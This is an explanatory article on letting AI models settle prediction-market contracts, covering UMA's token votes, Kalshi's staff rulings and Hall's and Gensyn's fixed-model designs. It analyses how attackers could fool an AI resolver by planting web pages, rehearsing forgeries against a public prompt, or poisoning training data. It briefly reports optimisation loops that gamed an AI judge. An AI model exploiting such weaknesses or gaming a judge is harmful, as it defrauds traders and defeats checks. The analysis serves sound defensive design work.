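# Risks of letting AI systems decide the outcomes that markets pay on

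## How a betting market settles a disputed fact

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election result, a peace deal or a day's rainfall. The two platforms that come up most often are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation. Polymarket handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

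Before a betting market can pay anyone, someone or something has to rule on what happened. The ruling is called the contract's resolution, and whoever or whatever makes it is the resolver. The resolver can be an exchange's staff, a vote or a data feed. Several developers now want to use an AI resolver, which is a language model, usually with web search, that reads the contract and the evidence and rules on the outcome. Automated contracts outside betting can also depend on outside facts. For example, an insurance contract that pays farmers after a drought needs data on whether it rained. Programmers call the mechanism that delivers such a fact an oracle.

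The resolver's ruling determines who gets paid, so people with money at stake have a reason to fool the resolver or gain control of it.

### What a contract pays on

In the basic contract, a Yes share pays $1 if the resolver rules Yes and nothing if the ruling is No. A No share does the reverse. One share of each always pays $1 in total, so the two prices add up to roughly $1, as DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes. Traders buy Yes when they think it is worth more than its price and sell when they think it is worth less. People therefore read a Yes price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of Yes.

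But a 30% chance of what? The usual answer is "of the event". Strictly, it is the chance of a Yes ruling, since only the ruling pays. Let *e* be the chance that the event happens, *a* the chance of a Yes ruling if it does, and *b* the chance of a Yes ruling if it does not. The chance of a Yes ruling, *s*, is then

*s* = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*.

A perfect resolver always rules Yes when the event happens (*a* = 1) and never when it doesn't (*b* = 0), so the probability of a Yes ruling, *s*, equals the probability of the event, *e*. Now suppose an event has a 10% chance and the resolver errs 5% of the time in either direction. The probability of a Yes ruling is 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14, so a contract that pays $1 on Yes has a fair price of 14 cents rather than 10. Nearly all of the distortion comes from false Yes rulings, because they can occur only when the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the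 time.

Real prices can be much further from the probability of the event. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a $16 million Polymarket contract on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. Late buyers paid 99 cents or more for Yes, and Yes won, although the government had released no documents. Their price makes most sense as a forecast of the vote that settled the contract.

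### Rules, source and resolver

A ruling depends on the contract's text, on the evidence that the text names, and on whoever applies the one to the other. The text is the resolution rules, which say what counts as Yes and what counts as No. The evidence is the resolution source: a map, a sensor, a website or a body of reporting. Designers separated the source from the resolver early. In *Augur* (2015), the white paper of a crypto prediction market, the person who creates a market picks both a source and a "designated reporter" who reads it, and other participants can dispute the report. (Polymarket muddies the terms a little in its documentation, where "resolution source" sometimes means the resolver.)

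One example is a Polymarket contract, live in December 2026, that asks whether coins will move from wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), the rules require an outflow or swap before the end of 31 December from a wallet that Arkham, a blockchain analytics firm, labels as Satoshi's. If Arkham withdraws the label, the transaction stops counting. If Arkham shuts down permanently, Polymarket relies on a consensus of credible sources instead. The contract therefore pays on what Arkham believes about a wallet. If Satoshi moved coins only from an unlabelled wallet, Yes would lose even if the resolver applied the rules carefully.

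Resolvers differ in how much judgment they exercise. At Kalshi, an in-house team checks the outcome against a source named in the contract. According to Kota, an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Traders usually get paid within hours, but they have to trust a single company.

Settling a contract with a price feed requires no judgment, because the same observations always give the same result. For contracts on whether an asset's price will rise or fall in a set period, Polymarket compares two time-weighted average prices from Chainlink, a company that supplies market data to blockchains. This method works for the price of Bitcoin but can't determine whether a peace deal has been reached.

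### The UMA process on Polymarket

Polymarket uses UMA to settle nearly everything that a price feed cannot. UMA is a crypto protocol whose token holders judge disputes. UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects.

A proposer first picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anybody then has two hours to challenge the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who answers wrongly, or too early, loses the whole bond. In August 2025, UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* reported that about 1.3% of proposals were disputed.

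A first dispute restarts the process, so a new proposer answers and a new two-hour window opens. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the link between UMA and Polymarket's newer contracts in July 2026, the software opens a replacement request, and the market follows that one. The disputed original still goes to UMA's voters, but their answer settles only that request and its bonds. One mistaken or malicious challenge therefore delays the market by hours instead of days.

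A second dispute sends the market to a vote of token holders, weighted by how many UMA tokens each voter has staked (locked up as a deposit). Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for both sides to post evidence on UMA's Discord server and about 48 more for the vote. In all, a disputed contract takes four to six days to settle.

The voting rules are meant to encourage honest voting. Voters submit encrypted votes and reveal them only after voting closes, so nobody can copy another voter. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* argues that people who cannot coordinate will settle on the truth because they expect others to give that answer. When the system launched in 2023, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a result required votes cast with at least 5 million tokens and the same answer from holders of 65% of staked tokens. A vote that misses either threshold rolls over to the next round, and after four such failures voters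 can delete the question.

Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. At launch, the penalty was 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote, so a voter with 100,000 tokens staked would lose 100 of them. A vote counts as wrong if it is in the minority, because the system has no other record of the truth to compare it with. If a false answer wins, its supporters lose nothing and collect a share of the penalty that honest voters pay. The rule deters carelessness and lone dissent, but it does much less to deter a bloc that expects to win. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some voters held bets on the contracts they judged.

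#### The limit on proposers

Until August 2025, anybody could propose an answer. UMA then let Polymarket restrict proposals, market by market, to a whitelist of approved accounts. UMA explained that many wrong proposals came from newcomers, sometimes encouraged by other users who wanted to profit by disputing the answer. The first whitelist had 37 accounts. Users qualified with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that the list also included staff of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the entity behind UMA. The whitelisted accounts already made 96% of all proposals and got 99.7% of them right, compared with 85.8% for everybody else.

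UMA soon lowered the requirement to five proposals at 95% accuracy over six months, and by November 2025 the list had grown to 177. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) credits the change with a 59% fall in wrong proposals and a 68% fall in disputes. Those figures compare August with the first month of enforcement, so a different mix of contracts could explain part of the drop. The Block reported that critics saw the whitelist as a step towards centralisation and argued that clearer contract wording could do more good. *Whitelist Address Standards*, from the independent guide PolymarketGuide, favours restricting proposals on sports scores and temperature readings, where a dispute is usually just a mistake, but leaving war-related contracts open to all, because discussion can change the answer.

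Most of this still holds in late 2026. Polymarket's documentation gives the same bond, window and two-dispute path. The Satoshi contract followed that path in December, when challengers disputed two consecutive Yes proposals. A contract on whether the company MicroStrategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026, with more than $60 million in trading volume, also followed it. According to The Defiant's *Featured Stories*, both disputed proposals in that case were No.

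The documentation says that anyone can propose an answer, but the July 2026 audit describes proposer whitelists as a working part of the system, so this is true only of markets without one. OpenZeppelin also found that only an approved account can make a UMA result final, and that an administrator or arbitrator at Polymarket can set a market's outcome directly as a backstop. Polymarket calls the whole process "decentralized, permissionless", which is a fair description of disputing and voting but a poor one of how answers are proposed and made final.

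### The jobs an AI resolver can take

An AI model could enter this machinery at several points, and how much damage it could do depends on who can reverse it.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* suggests using an AI model as the proposer, meaning that it gives the first answer and people can challenge it. The developers would fix the model and its prompt before betting opens, and token holders could overturn its answer only by a supermajority. An error would stand if nobody challenged it or if too few token holders voted to overturn it.

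When an AI model is the sole judge, its decision determines who gets paid. Vinfotech's *Settle Every Prediction Market Automatically* advertises software to market operators that finds sources, gathers evidence, judges the outcome and settles the market, with "no manual settlement required". This sales page is evidence that the service is on offer, but not that any large platform has bought it.

Gensyn sketches a process in which a cheap model rules first, any party can pay for a more expensive model to review the case, and a token vote is the last resort. Passing a case to the next stage is called escalation. The appeal model would review only the cases that somebody contests. These would be few, but they would be the hard ones, with an interested party on each side.

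An AI adviser has no formal power. It summarises the evidence or suggests an answer, and people make the ruling. Its influence depends on how closely they check its work, and a voter with a dozen disputes to settle may not check closely.

Most current use is at this weak end. Polymarket's documentation describes no rulings by an AI model in either UMA or the price feeds. UMA does have a bot, OOTruthBot, but its role appears to be advisory. CoinMarketCap's *Latest UMA (UMA) News Update*, a weak source, describes it as summarising discussions and flagging problems. Kota describes the same bot as resolving questions itself, at about half a cent each, but under UMA's published rules, bonded accounts make proposals and staked voters settle disputes. Chainlink has gone further, in tests that did not affect anyone's payout. Its *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes running an AI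 resolver on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket contracts with over $100,000 in trading volume each.

AI may already be more involved in settling markets than its formal roles suggest. UMA whitelists proposers based on the number and accuracy of their proposals, so a program can qualify as well as a person can. According to PolymarketGuide, bots already submit proposals, which are sometimes disputed because of programming errors. The published criteria would not stop the owner of a whitelisted account from letting a language model choose the answer, and traders would have no way to tell. AI could also be given a formal role. Polymarket says that a central component in its newer contracts accepts results from several reporting modules, so an AI module could presumably be added alongside UMA without a redesign.

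### Why resolution is a different task from forecasting

AI systems have become strong forecasters, but a good forecaster is not necessarily a good resolver, and Kota distinguishes the two. A forecaster gives a probability for something that has not happened yet and is tested on calibration, meaning that about 70% of the events it rates at 70% should occur. A resolver has to establish whether something did happen, under the criteria of a particular contract. Kota compares this to fact verification, where a system looks up evidence for a claim and marks it true or false.

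The contract pays $1 or nothing, so a resolver cannot stop at a 70% probability, as a forecaster can. The resolver must either issue a ruling or pass the case to someone else.

A resolver must also work out whether the event fell inside the contract's window and whether a news report describes that event or an earlier one. Besides Yes and No, it needs a third answer, "not yet". The Satoshi contract could resolve Yes on any day in December, but No could not be correct until the month was over. A model that searches the web on 6 December, finds no qualifying transaction and answers No has read the evidence correctly, but its ruling is wrong and it would forfeit its bond on Polymarket.

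Forecasters and resolvers differ most sharply in how they should treat the market price. The price is excellent evidence for a forecaster because it pools what many traders know, but a resolver has to ignore it. If the price influences the ruling, a trader can make a Yes ruling more likely by buying Yes shares and pushing up the price. Designers use "neutrality" to mean that a ruling does not depend on who has bet what. A model that searches the web can lose neutrality by accident, since news articles about a disputed contract often quote the odds.

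### The attacker's sum

Suppose somebody buys *N* Yes shares at an average price *p* and then spends *C* on an attack: a bribe, a forged document, a heated thermometer. Let *s* now be the chance of a Yes ruling with the attack under way. The shares cost *Np* and return *Ns* on average, so the expected profit is

*N*(*s* − *p*) − *C*.

The attack pays when *s* is greater than *p* + *C*/*N*.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker buys 100,000 shares at 10 cents each, for $10,000, and spends another $20,000 on the attack. The attack's cost per share, *C*/*N*, is 20 cents, so the attack is profitable on average if it raises the chance of a Yes ruling, *s*, above 30%. If it raises the chance to 50%, the expected profit is 100,000 × 0.40 − $20,000, or $20,000, though the attacker would still lose $30,000 half the time. With only 20,000 shares, the same attack could not be profitable, because *C*/*N*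 would be $1 and *s* would have to exceed 1.10, which is impossible for a probability.

A resolver's ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Accuracy on past questions measures how often the resolver errs when nobody is trying to manipulate it, but the formula uses the error rate under manipulation, on the contract the attacker chose.

Buying 100,000 shares pushes the price up, so a thinly traded market limits how much an attacker can gain. But many potential attackers already own their shares. The purchase money is spent whether or not they attack, so what matters to them is how much *s* exceeds the chance of a Yes ruling without the attack. For a trader about to lose everything, that chance is close to zero, so almost any improvement is worth paying for.

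The cheapest attack under UMA's rules is to propose a false outcome. The attacker risks a $750 bond, needs a whitelisted account where the whitelist applies, and succeeds only if nobody objects within two hours. Attacking the vote costs far more. UMA has long assumed that its token would become worthless if someone bought or bribed a majority of the vote to get a false ruling, and it calls that loss the cost of corruption. UMA concedes that this assumption is "probably not entirely true", because an attacker could still sell the tokens for something afterwards. It therefore makes stakers wait seven days to withdraw, so the price has time to fall first. With an AI resolver, an attack might cost no more than publishing a web page that the model will read.

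People who accept this arithmetic disagree about who should rule. Some, including Gensyn, want a fixed model to decide, because it has no stake in the result and nobody can change its weights or prompt after betting opens. Others want people to decide, because people can consider what a badly worded contract was meant to cover and can be held accountable for their rulings. Kota would let AI settle the questions on which several models agree with high confidence and send the rest to human arbitration. Still others think some contracts should never be listed, because their wording is too loose or their evidence too easy to fake for any resolver to settle them safely.

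## The case for letting a fixed AI model decide

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, wants traders to know exactly what will judge a contract before they bet on it. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he proposes that whoever creates a contract also choose a language model to settle it. The creator names a dated version of the model, writes its exact prompt and specifies which sources it can read. A blockchain stores these choices so that nobody can change them afterwards. Traders can inspect them and decline to bet if they dislike them. When the contract ends, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who wins the money.

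Hall's main complaint is that traders have to guess how existing resolvers will rule. In 2024, traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A resolver could follow official information, which favoured Maduro, or a consensus of credible reporting, which favoured the opposition. Hall sees the same problem in ordinary finance. Credit default swaps pay out when a borrower defaults, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has happened. Critics also accuse those committees of opacity and conflicts of interest.

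Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised computing networks for AI, argues in *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* that it matters more for a resolution mechanism to be "binding" than to be smart or correct. If a platform can still "clarify" a contract's rules after people have bet, as Polymarket can, traders can profit by predicting what the platform will do instead of predicting the event. Gensyn would fix every step in advance, including the appeals. A simple script might rule first, then a language model, then a panel of models. Gensyn considers such a mechanism robust if it still reaches an answer by known steps when the facts are unclear, even if the answer is wrong.

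Both Hall and Gensyn have ties to investors in this industry. Hall works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z, also known as Andreessen Horowitz, and advises technology companies and blockchain projects. The firm joined a $1 billion funding round for Kalshi in May 2026, according to The Block's *Kalshi hits $22 billion valuation after $1 billion raise led by Coatue* (2026). It joined another round in October that valued Kalshi at $40 billion, according to Sacra, which tracks private companies. Its crypto arm led funding rounds for Gensyn in 2023 and 2025, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Delphi is Gensyn's betting platform, which uses AI models to settle its markets. Anyone can check Gensyn's mathematics, but these ties are a reason to examine its assumptions more closely.

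### Hall's four tests

Hall wants a resolver to resist manipulation, be reasonably accurate, let traders see in advance how it works, and be neutral between them. A fixed model does best on transparency, because anyone can read the prompt and it can't be changed while the market is open. Even after reading the prompt, though, traders may have to run the model to find out how it would rule in a hard case.

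There is also a strong case that a fixed model is neutral. It owns no tokens and cannot take a bribe, and any biases it has were there before anyone placed a bet. But the people who set it up can have a stake. On Delphi, a market's creator picks the model from a list, writes the prompt that will settle the market, and keeps a position in that market, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*. The company supplies templates that call for definitions, sources and edge cases, and a careful trader could spot a crudely slanted prompt. A subtler slant, such as relying on a source that usually reports late, would be easier to miss and would remain once the prompt was locked.

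Hall offers the least evidence on accuracy, where the argument rests on how fast reasoning models are improving and on experiments still under way. Such a model would also have to get the timing right. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in the ruling "too early", compared with 25% for Yes and 19% for No. In Hall's scheme the model runs "at resolution time", but someone has to decide when that is. If a contract can resolve Yes on any day, the model may have to check every day. If it wrongly answers Yes in 1% of daily checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false Yes over 30 days is 26%.

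Hall claims that a fixed model strongly resists manipulation but is not immune to it. Nobody can edit the model's weights after the creator has committed to them, so an attacker would have to corrupt the sources that the model reads or poison its training data. Hall considers poisoning impractical because the attacker would have to act long before the contract exists, at high cost and with an uncertain payoff. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, lists poisoning as a risk of AI oracles, along with the more ordinary risk that a model repeats a false statement from its training data. Hall concedes that planting stories in small news outlets may be feasible, and recommends prompts that draw on several independent sources.

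Hall also worries that traders will struggle to compare contracts if every creator picks a different model, and recommends that the industry converge on a few tested defaults. However, a shared default would let an attacker reuse one successful trick on many contracts. Hall suggests starting with low-stakes contracts and letting people decide which models to trust and what to do about obviously wrong answers. But someone who can set aside an obviously wrong ruling has much of the discretion that Hall wants to remove.

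### Gensyn's case for a higher voting threshold

In Gensyn's design, token holders need a supermajority to overturn the model's first ruling. The best value for the required share of votes, *α*, depends on *ε*, the probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose an attacker controls a share *q* of the votes and everybody else votes honestly. To overturn a correct ruling by the model, the attacker needs *q* to be at least *α*. To protect a false ruling, the attacker only needs *q* to be greater than 1 − *α*, because the honest voters then hold less than the *α* they need to correct it. With an 80% threshold, overturning a correct ruling takes 80% of the votes, but protecting a false one takes just over 20%.

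Gensyn measures the ease of each attack as one minus the share of votes it requires, and multiplies that by the probability that the attacker gets the opportunity. This gives (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) for overturning a correct ruling and *εα* for protecting a false one. The design's vulnerability, *δ*, is whichever is larger:

*δ* = max{(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), *εα*}.

Raising the threshold makes correct rulings harder to overturn but false rulings easier to protect. The best threshold is therefore the one at which the two terms are equal:

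(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) = *εα*.

The left side expands to 1 − *ε* − *α* + *εα*. The *εα* cancels, which leaves *α* = 1 − *ε*. At that threshold, both terms equal *ε*(1 − *ε*). A model that errs 5% of the time should therefore have a threshold of 95%, which makes its vulnerability 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. With a simple majority vote, the same model's vulnerability would be 47.5%.

The calculation changes if bettors can influence the first ruling, as they can when a person with money on the outcome proposes the answer. An attacker can then push the error probability *ε* to whatever value does the most damage. At *ε* = 0 the formula gives 1 − *α*, and at *ε* = 1 it gives *α*, so the worst case is the larger of those two. The designer can do no better than *α* = 1/2, which gives a vulnerability of 1/2. Gensyn concludes that UMA cannot improve on a simple majority, because its proposers can see the bets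 before they answer. (The comparison is approximate, since UMA's 2023 rules required 65% agreement.)

The 4.75% is an index for comparing designs, not the probability that an attack will succeed. That probability depends on how many votes the attacker has, which the formula omits. The index can also rank designs strangely. Gensyn remarks that even a potato would be harder to manipulate than UMA's proposers, since no bet can influence a potato. Few traders would want a coin to decide their contract, yet a fair coin that is wrong half the time scores 25% with a simple majority vote. By this formula, that is twice as good as the 50% for a process that bettors can influence.

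The assumption that everyone except the attacker votes honestly is also doubtful. UMA penalizes voters on the losing side, which gives people a reason to back the answer they expect to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a vote on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Polymarket advised No two minutes before the deadline, saw that the vote was heading for Yes, and changed its advice. The final vote was 99% Yes. The article considers this a genuine breakdown of the oracle. A 95% threshold could make such herding worse if UMA's penalties stayed in place, because voters who expected the model's ruling to stand would expect to lose money by voting to correct it.

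### When bettors can change the evidence

Gensyn's result relies on a particular definition of neutrality, under which the ruling may depend on the true answer and the state of the world, but not on who has bet what. The state of the world includes all the evidence about the event. For a contract on whether it rained on Tuesday, it includes the weather and every gauge reading and news report about it.

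A model can count as neutral even when a trader determines its ruling. Suppose a trader bets on rain and then pours water into the gauge. The model rules from the false reading that it rained, just as it would if a sprinkler had wet the gauge by accident. It still counts as neutral because the false reading is now part of the state of the world, and given that state, the ruling does not depend on anybody's bets.

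The proof fails at the next step because Gensyn defines the error probability *ε* for a given state of the world, then treats it as fixed when choosing the threshold. If bettors can change the state of the world, they can change *ε* too, and the vulnerability can be far higher than *ε*(1 − *ε*). The 4.75% therefore applies only when bettors can't tamper with the evidence. Gensyn knows about this gap. It lists a Paris temperature sensor, which someone may have heated with a hairdryer, among the failures that motivated its design. It also names robust data sources as a separate requirement and leaves the full treatment for later work.

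A high threshold can give worse results when the evidence is not clean. The table applies Gensyn's formula to a 95% threshold, which a designer chose because the model erred on 5% of past contracts, and compares the result with that of a simple majority vote.

| Model's error rate under attack | Vulnerability, 95% threshold | Vulnerability, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 40% |
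| 35% | 33.25% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% |

The 95% threshold is safer only if attackers cannot push the error rate above about 34%. That may be a reasonable assumption for a contract on a national election result, which thousands of outlets report, but it looks much less reasonable for a contract that depends on one thermometer.

A 95% threshold also makes the model's mistakes very hard to fix. Anyone with just over 5% of the votes can block a correction, even if every other voter agrees that the ruling is false. Gensyn cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found nine wallets controlling nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. Those wallets average about 5% each, so at least one of them could probably block a correction alone. A holder of 6% has almost no hope of overturning a correct ruling and would do better to spend the money on faking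 the evidence.

Traders can sometimes change the event as well as the evidence. *SoK* mentions research whose findings are consistent with traders manipulating the price of Bitcoin just before short contracts on that price settled. In such a case the resolver would report the price correctly, so neither a better model nor a different voting threshold would help.

Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* proposes paying people for evidence as well as for accurate forecasts, and using the evidence gathered during trading to settle the market. This could bring out facts that no news outlet has reported. But if traders supply the evidence the model reads, that evidence is no longer independent of their bets. The neutrality result would then not apply, so the design would have to make honest evidence more profitable than false evidence.

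### Errors that an attacker can find

A single error rate hides which mistakes the model makes. In a contract with many possible outcomes, an attacker who has bet on one false outcome needs the model to make that particular mistake. Gensyn writes *ε*\* for the probability of the mistake that the attacker needs, and the best threshold becomes

*α* = (1 − *ε*)/(1 − *ε* + *ε*\*).

If a contract has six outcomes and the model is wrong 5% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the five wrong answers, then *ε*\* is 1%, the best threshold is about 99%, and the vulnerability falls to about 1%. A Yes/No contract doesn't get this benefit because it has only one wrong answer.

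Designers also cannot assume that errors will be evenly spread. Gensyn acknowledges that language models tend to side with whichever account sounds more confident, and that they are more reliable in some subjects, languages and time periods than in others. An attacker can learn these patterns and exploit them.

Error rates also differ from contract to contract. A platform might have 90% simple contracts, on which the model errs 1% of the time, and 10% hard ones, on which it errs 41% of the time. Its overall error rate would be 5%, so the formula would give a 95% threshold. But on the hard contracts the vulnerability would be 0.41 × 0.95, or about 39%, and an attacker can choose to bet only on those.

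Troublesome contracts may not be hard to find. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, published in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, describes how a research team collected 10,000 sets of resolution rules from Kalshi and Polymarket and had a language model grade them for ten kinds of flaw. The team then trained a program to predict disputes from the grades. Given one disputed contract and one undisputed contract, the program picked the disputed one about three times in four. Vague questions, unclear names and missing sources were among the strongest warning signs. The team acknowledges that the grading model might have memorized some of the disputes during training, and an AI resolver would not necessarily get a disputed contract wrong. Still, a platform could use such grades to keep badly worded contracts away from an AI resolver, and an attacker could use them to pick targets.

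Gensyn's answer to uneven errors is to have the model estimate its own chance of error on each contract and set the threshold accordingly. If the model put that chance at 20%, overturning its ruling would take 80% of the votes. This works only if the model's estimates are calibrated and bettors cannot influence them. A good forgery could break both conditions. If a fake document led the model to rule wrongly and put its chance of error at 1%, the threshold would rise to 99%, and just over 1% of the votes could protect the false ruling.

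The company also suggests auditing a model on contracts that have already settled and paying people to find its biases. Such an audit would catch a model that handles Spanish-language sources badly, for example. It would be a weaker test of how the model handles forged evidence, unless the auditors added forgeries.

### What predictability is worth

Hall answers the objection that models make mistakes: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." If traders know a model's tendencies, they can account for them in the price.

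The case for letting a fixed AI model decide is largely right for someone who only wants a fair bet. If the model's known errors make a Yes share on an event with a 10% chance worth 14 cents, a trader can pay 14 cents and has no reason to feel cheated. A fixed model also spares traders the risk that somebody will reinterpret the rules after they have bet.

Predictable rulings help traders more than they help people who use the market for information or insurance. A newspaper reader who sees a price of 14 cents will read it as a 14% chance of the event. A business that bought Yes shares as insurance gets nothing if the event happens and the model wrongly rules No, even if everyone knew that the model sometimes makes that mistake. Hall criticises current markets because their prices mix the chance of the event with guesses about how the resolver will rule. Prices would still mix the two under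 a predictable but inaccurate model, although traders could separate them more easily.

One of Hall's own examples suggests that predictability is not enough. A contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end named the Office of Personnel Management's website in advance as its source. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office did not update its site until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. a16z crypto presents the case as a failure, even though a fixed model instructed to follow that website would have made the same ruling.

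Predictability also helps attackers, because they can rehearse. Somebody who wants to fool a committee with a forged document gets one attempt and does not know how the members will react. If the model and the prompt are public, the attacker can test a draft in private, see how the model rules, and revise it. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts works is about 99%. The attacker can wait until a draft works before buying any shares, so the failed drafts cost almost nothing.

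*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar problem outside betting, in software that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get a better score from an AI judge. In production systems, this optimisation led to prompts that copied the judge's phrasing and caused the correct labels to leak out of the test environment. Fixed, rule-based checks contained these problems. The judge was scoring AI agents instead of reading the news, and nobody was trying to steal money, but an attacker preparing to fool an AI resolver would follow the same loop of trying something, reading the result and trying again.

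Rehearsing against a fixed model does not guarantee an attacker the same answer on the day of the ruling, because the model may then read pages that the attacker does not control. It may also answer differently when given the same prompt twice, as Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out. Honest traders can run the model themselves, notice that a new web page has changed its answer, and publish a rebuttal. But they need time to do this, and an attacker who knows when the model will run can publish the page at the last minute.

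Some of the features that make a model easier to check also make it easier to attack. On one tier of Delphi, Gensyn runs models in an environment designed to give identical outputs every time, so that a losing trader can rerun a ruling and verify it. This also makes an attacker's trial runs a more reliable guide to how the model will rule. Gensyn claims only that the design "makes the failure modes legible", not that its AI judge is infallible, and attackers can study those failure modes too. *Building Delphi* describes rerunning a ruling to check it but mentions no vote to overturn it, so a trader could confirm that the model had been fooled and still lose the money.

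A creator could hide the prompt until the end and publish only its cryptographic fingerprint, which would prove that nobody had altered it. This would keep attackers from testing attacks against the exact wording, but traders could not read the prompt before betting, so the design would fail Hall's transparency test.

Committing to a fixed model also means that nobody can repair it. When a year-long contract ends, a year-old model has to judge evidence from attackers who have the latest models. If somebody discovers how to fool the model, every open contract that relies on it stays exposed until the contract settles. The platform could reserve the right to replace a broken model, but whoever held that right could also use it to change the result.

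## The case for human judges, and the record of token-holder votes

Most arguments for human judges start from the point that a person can see that a ruling is absurd and change it, while a locked model can't. Supporters of human judges disagree about which people should judge. UMA relies on token holders, Kalshi on its own staff, and the credit market on committees of banks and investors. Under a newer proposal, an AI resolver would rule first and people would step in only for the cases that need them.

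### The argument for token votes

Supporters of token votes argue that corrupting a vote should cost an attacker more than it earns, because a false ruling would reduce the value of the attacker's own tokens. A token vote also has no head office, so a government or a rich trader who wants a particular answer has no obvious person to pressure.

They add that few contracts ever need a vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) cites a statement from Polymarket that 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over 12 months. The rest needed only a bond and a fairly short wait. A slow, contentious vote may be tolerable as a last resort, much as lawsuits are in ordinary business.

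Chepkova reports that Scout, a prominent voter who admitted to regularly voting on their own bets, defended the practice to the Wall Street Journal by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The point is fair, because someone with money on an obscure contract has probably read the rules and followed the news, while a disinterested voter may have done neither.

Token votes are also unusually easy to audit. Votes and bets both leave public records on a blockchain, so outsiders can check whether voters had bet on the outcome they were judging, which outsiders can't do for Kalshi's staff.

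### Exchange staff who answer for their rulings

The case for having exchange staff decide outcomes is that traders know who is responsible. Kalshi settles disputes itself, under rules it files with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). A trader who thinks a ruling is wrong can complain to the regulator or sue the company. Staff can also call a source, wait for better evidence and compare the case with earlier ones.

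The firm that rules on outcomes also writes the contracts, so it bears the consequences of its own sloppy wording. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to prevent disputes with provisions for "all possible event scenarios". Roberts (2025) wrote in Fortune that Kalshi's "buttoned-up legal approach" to disputes gave it an edge over Polymarket.

Polymarket's terms of use, by contrast, disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes the case of Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Wilhelm learned that Polymarket would not decide the question. Nic Carter, a crypto investor,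 told the Journal that such decisions should be "Polymarket's responsibility".

The value of this accountability depends on whether anybody uses it. A regulator may care that an exchange follows its own procedures but have no view on a disputed outcome, such as whether Cardi B performed at the February 2026 Super Bowl. Kalshi called her appearance ambiguous while Polymarket paid out on it, according to Fortune's *Polymarket* page. An exchange also has a commercial reason to keep its biggest customers happy. Domer, a professional trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither Kalshi nor Polymarket has got resolution right.

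### Committees of dealers

In 2009, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, set up a Determinations Committee for each region to rule on credit default swaps. Each committee has seats for ten dealers and five investment firms, and declaring a default takes 80% of the votes. If the members can't reach 80% on a question, it can go to an outside panel of three reviewers.

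Like UMA's voters, committee members often have positions in the contracts they judge. But each firm has one vote however much it trades, so nobody can buy more influence. The committees also publish how each firm voted. A bank that backed an indefensible ruling would have to explain it to clients and regulators, and would still have to deal with the same counterparties.

These protections did not end the complaints. In 2024, ISDA published a review it had commissioned from the law firm Linklaters. The review covered perceived conflicts of interest, the lack of explanation for rulings, and whether firms would keep bearing the cost of membership. It recommended adding independent members and putting a separate body in charge of the committees' rules. So even named professionals with reputations to lose had not persuaded market participants that interested parties should judge alone. The committees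 also handle only a small number of defaults, and it would be hard to assemble fifteen financial firms for every disputed bet.

### AI first and people for disputes

The argument for AI-first resolution is that voters don't have time to research every dispute. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket contracts in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. That is about 11 new disputes a day. Each vote runs for 48 to 96 hours, so a conscientious voter would have between 23 and 46 open at any time. Spending half an hour researching each new dispute would take nearly six hours a day. Few people will do that, so the rest have to skip votes, copy someone or hand their votes to a pool.

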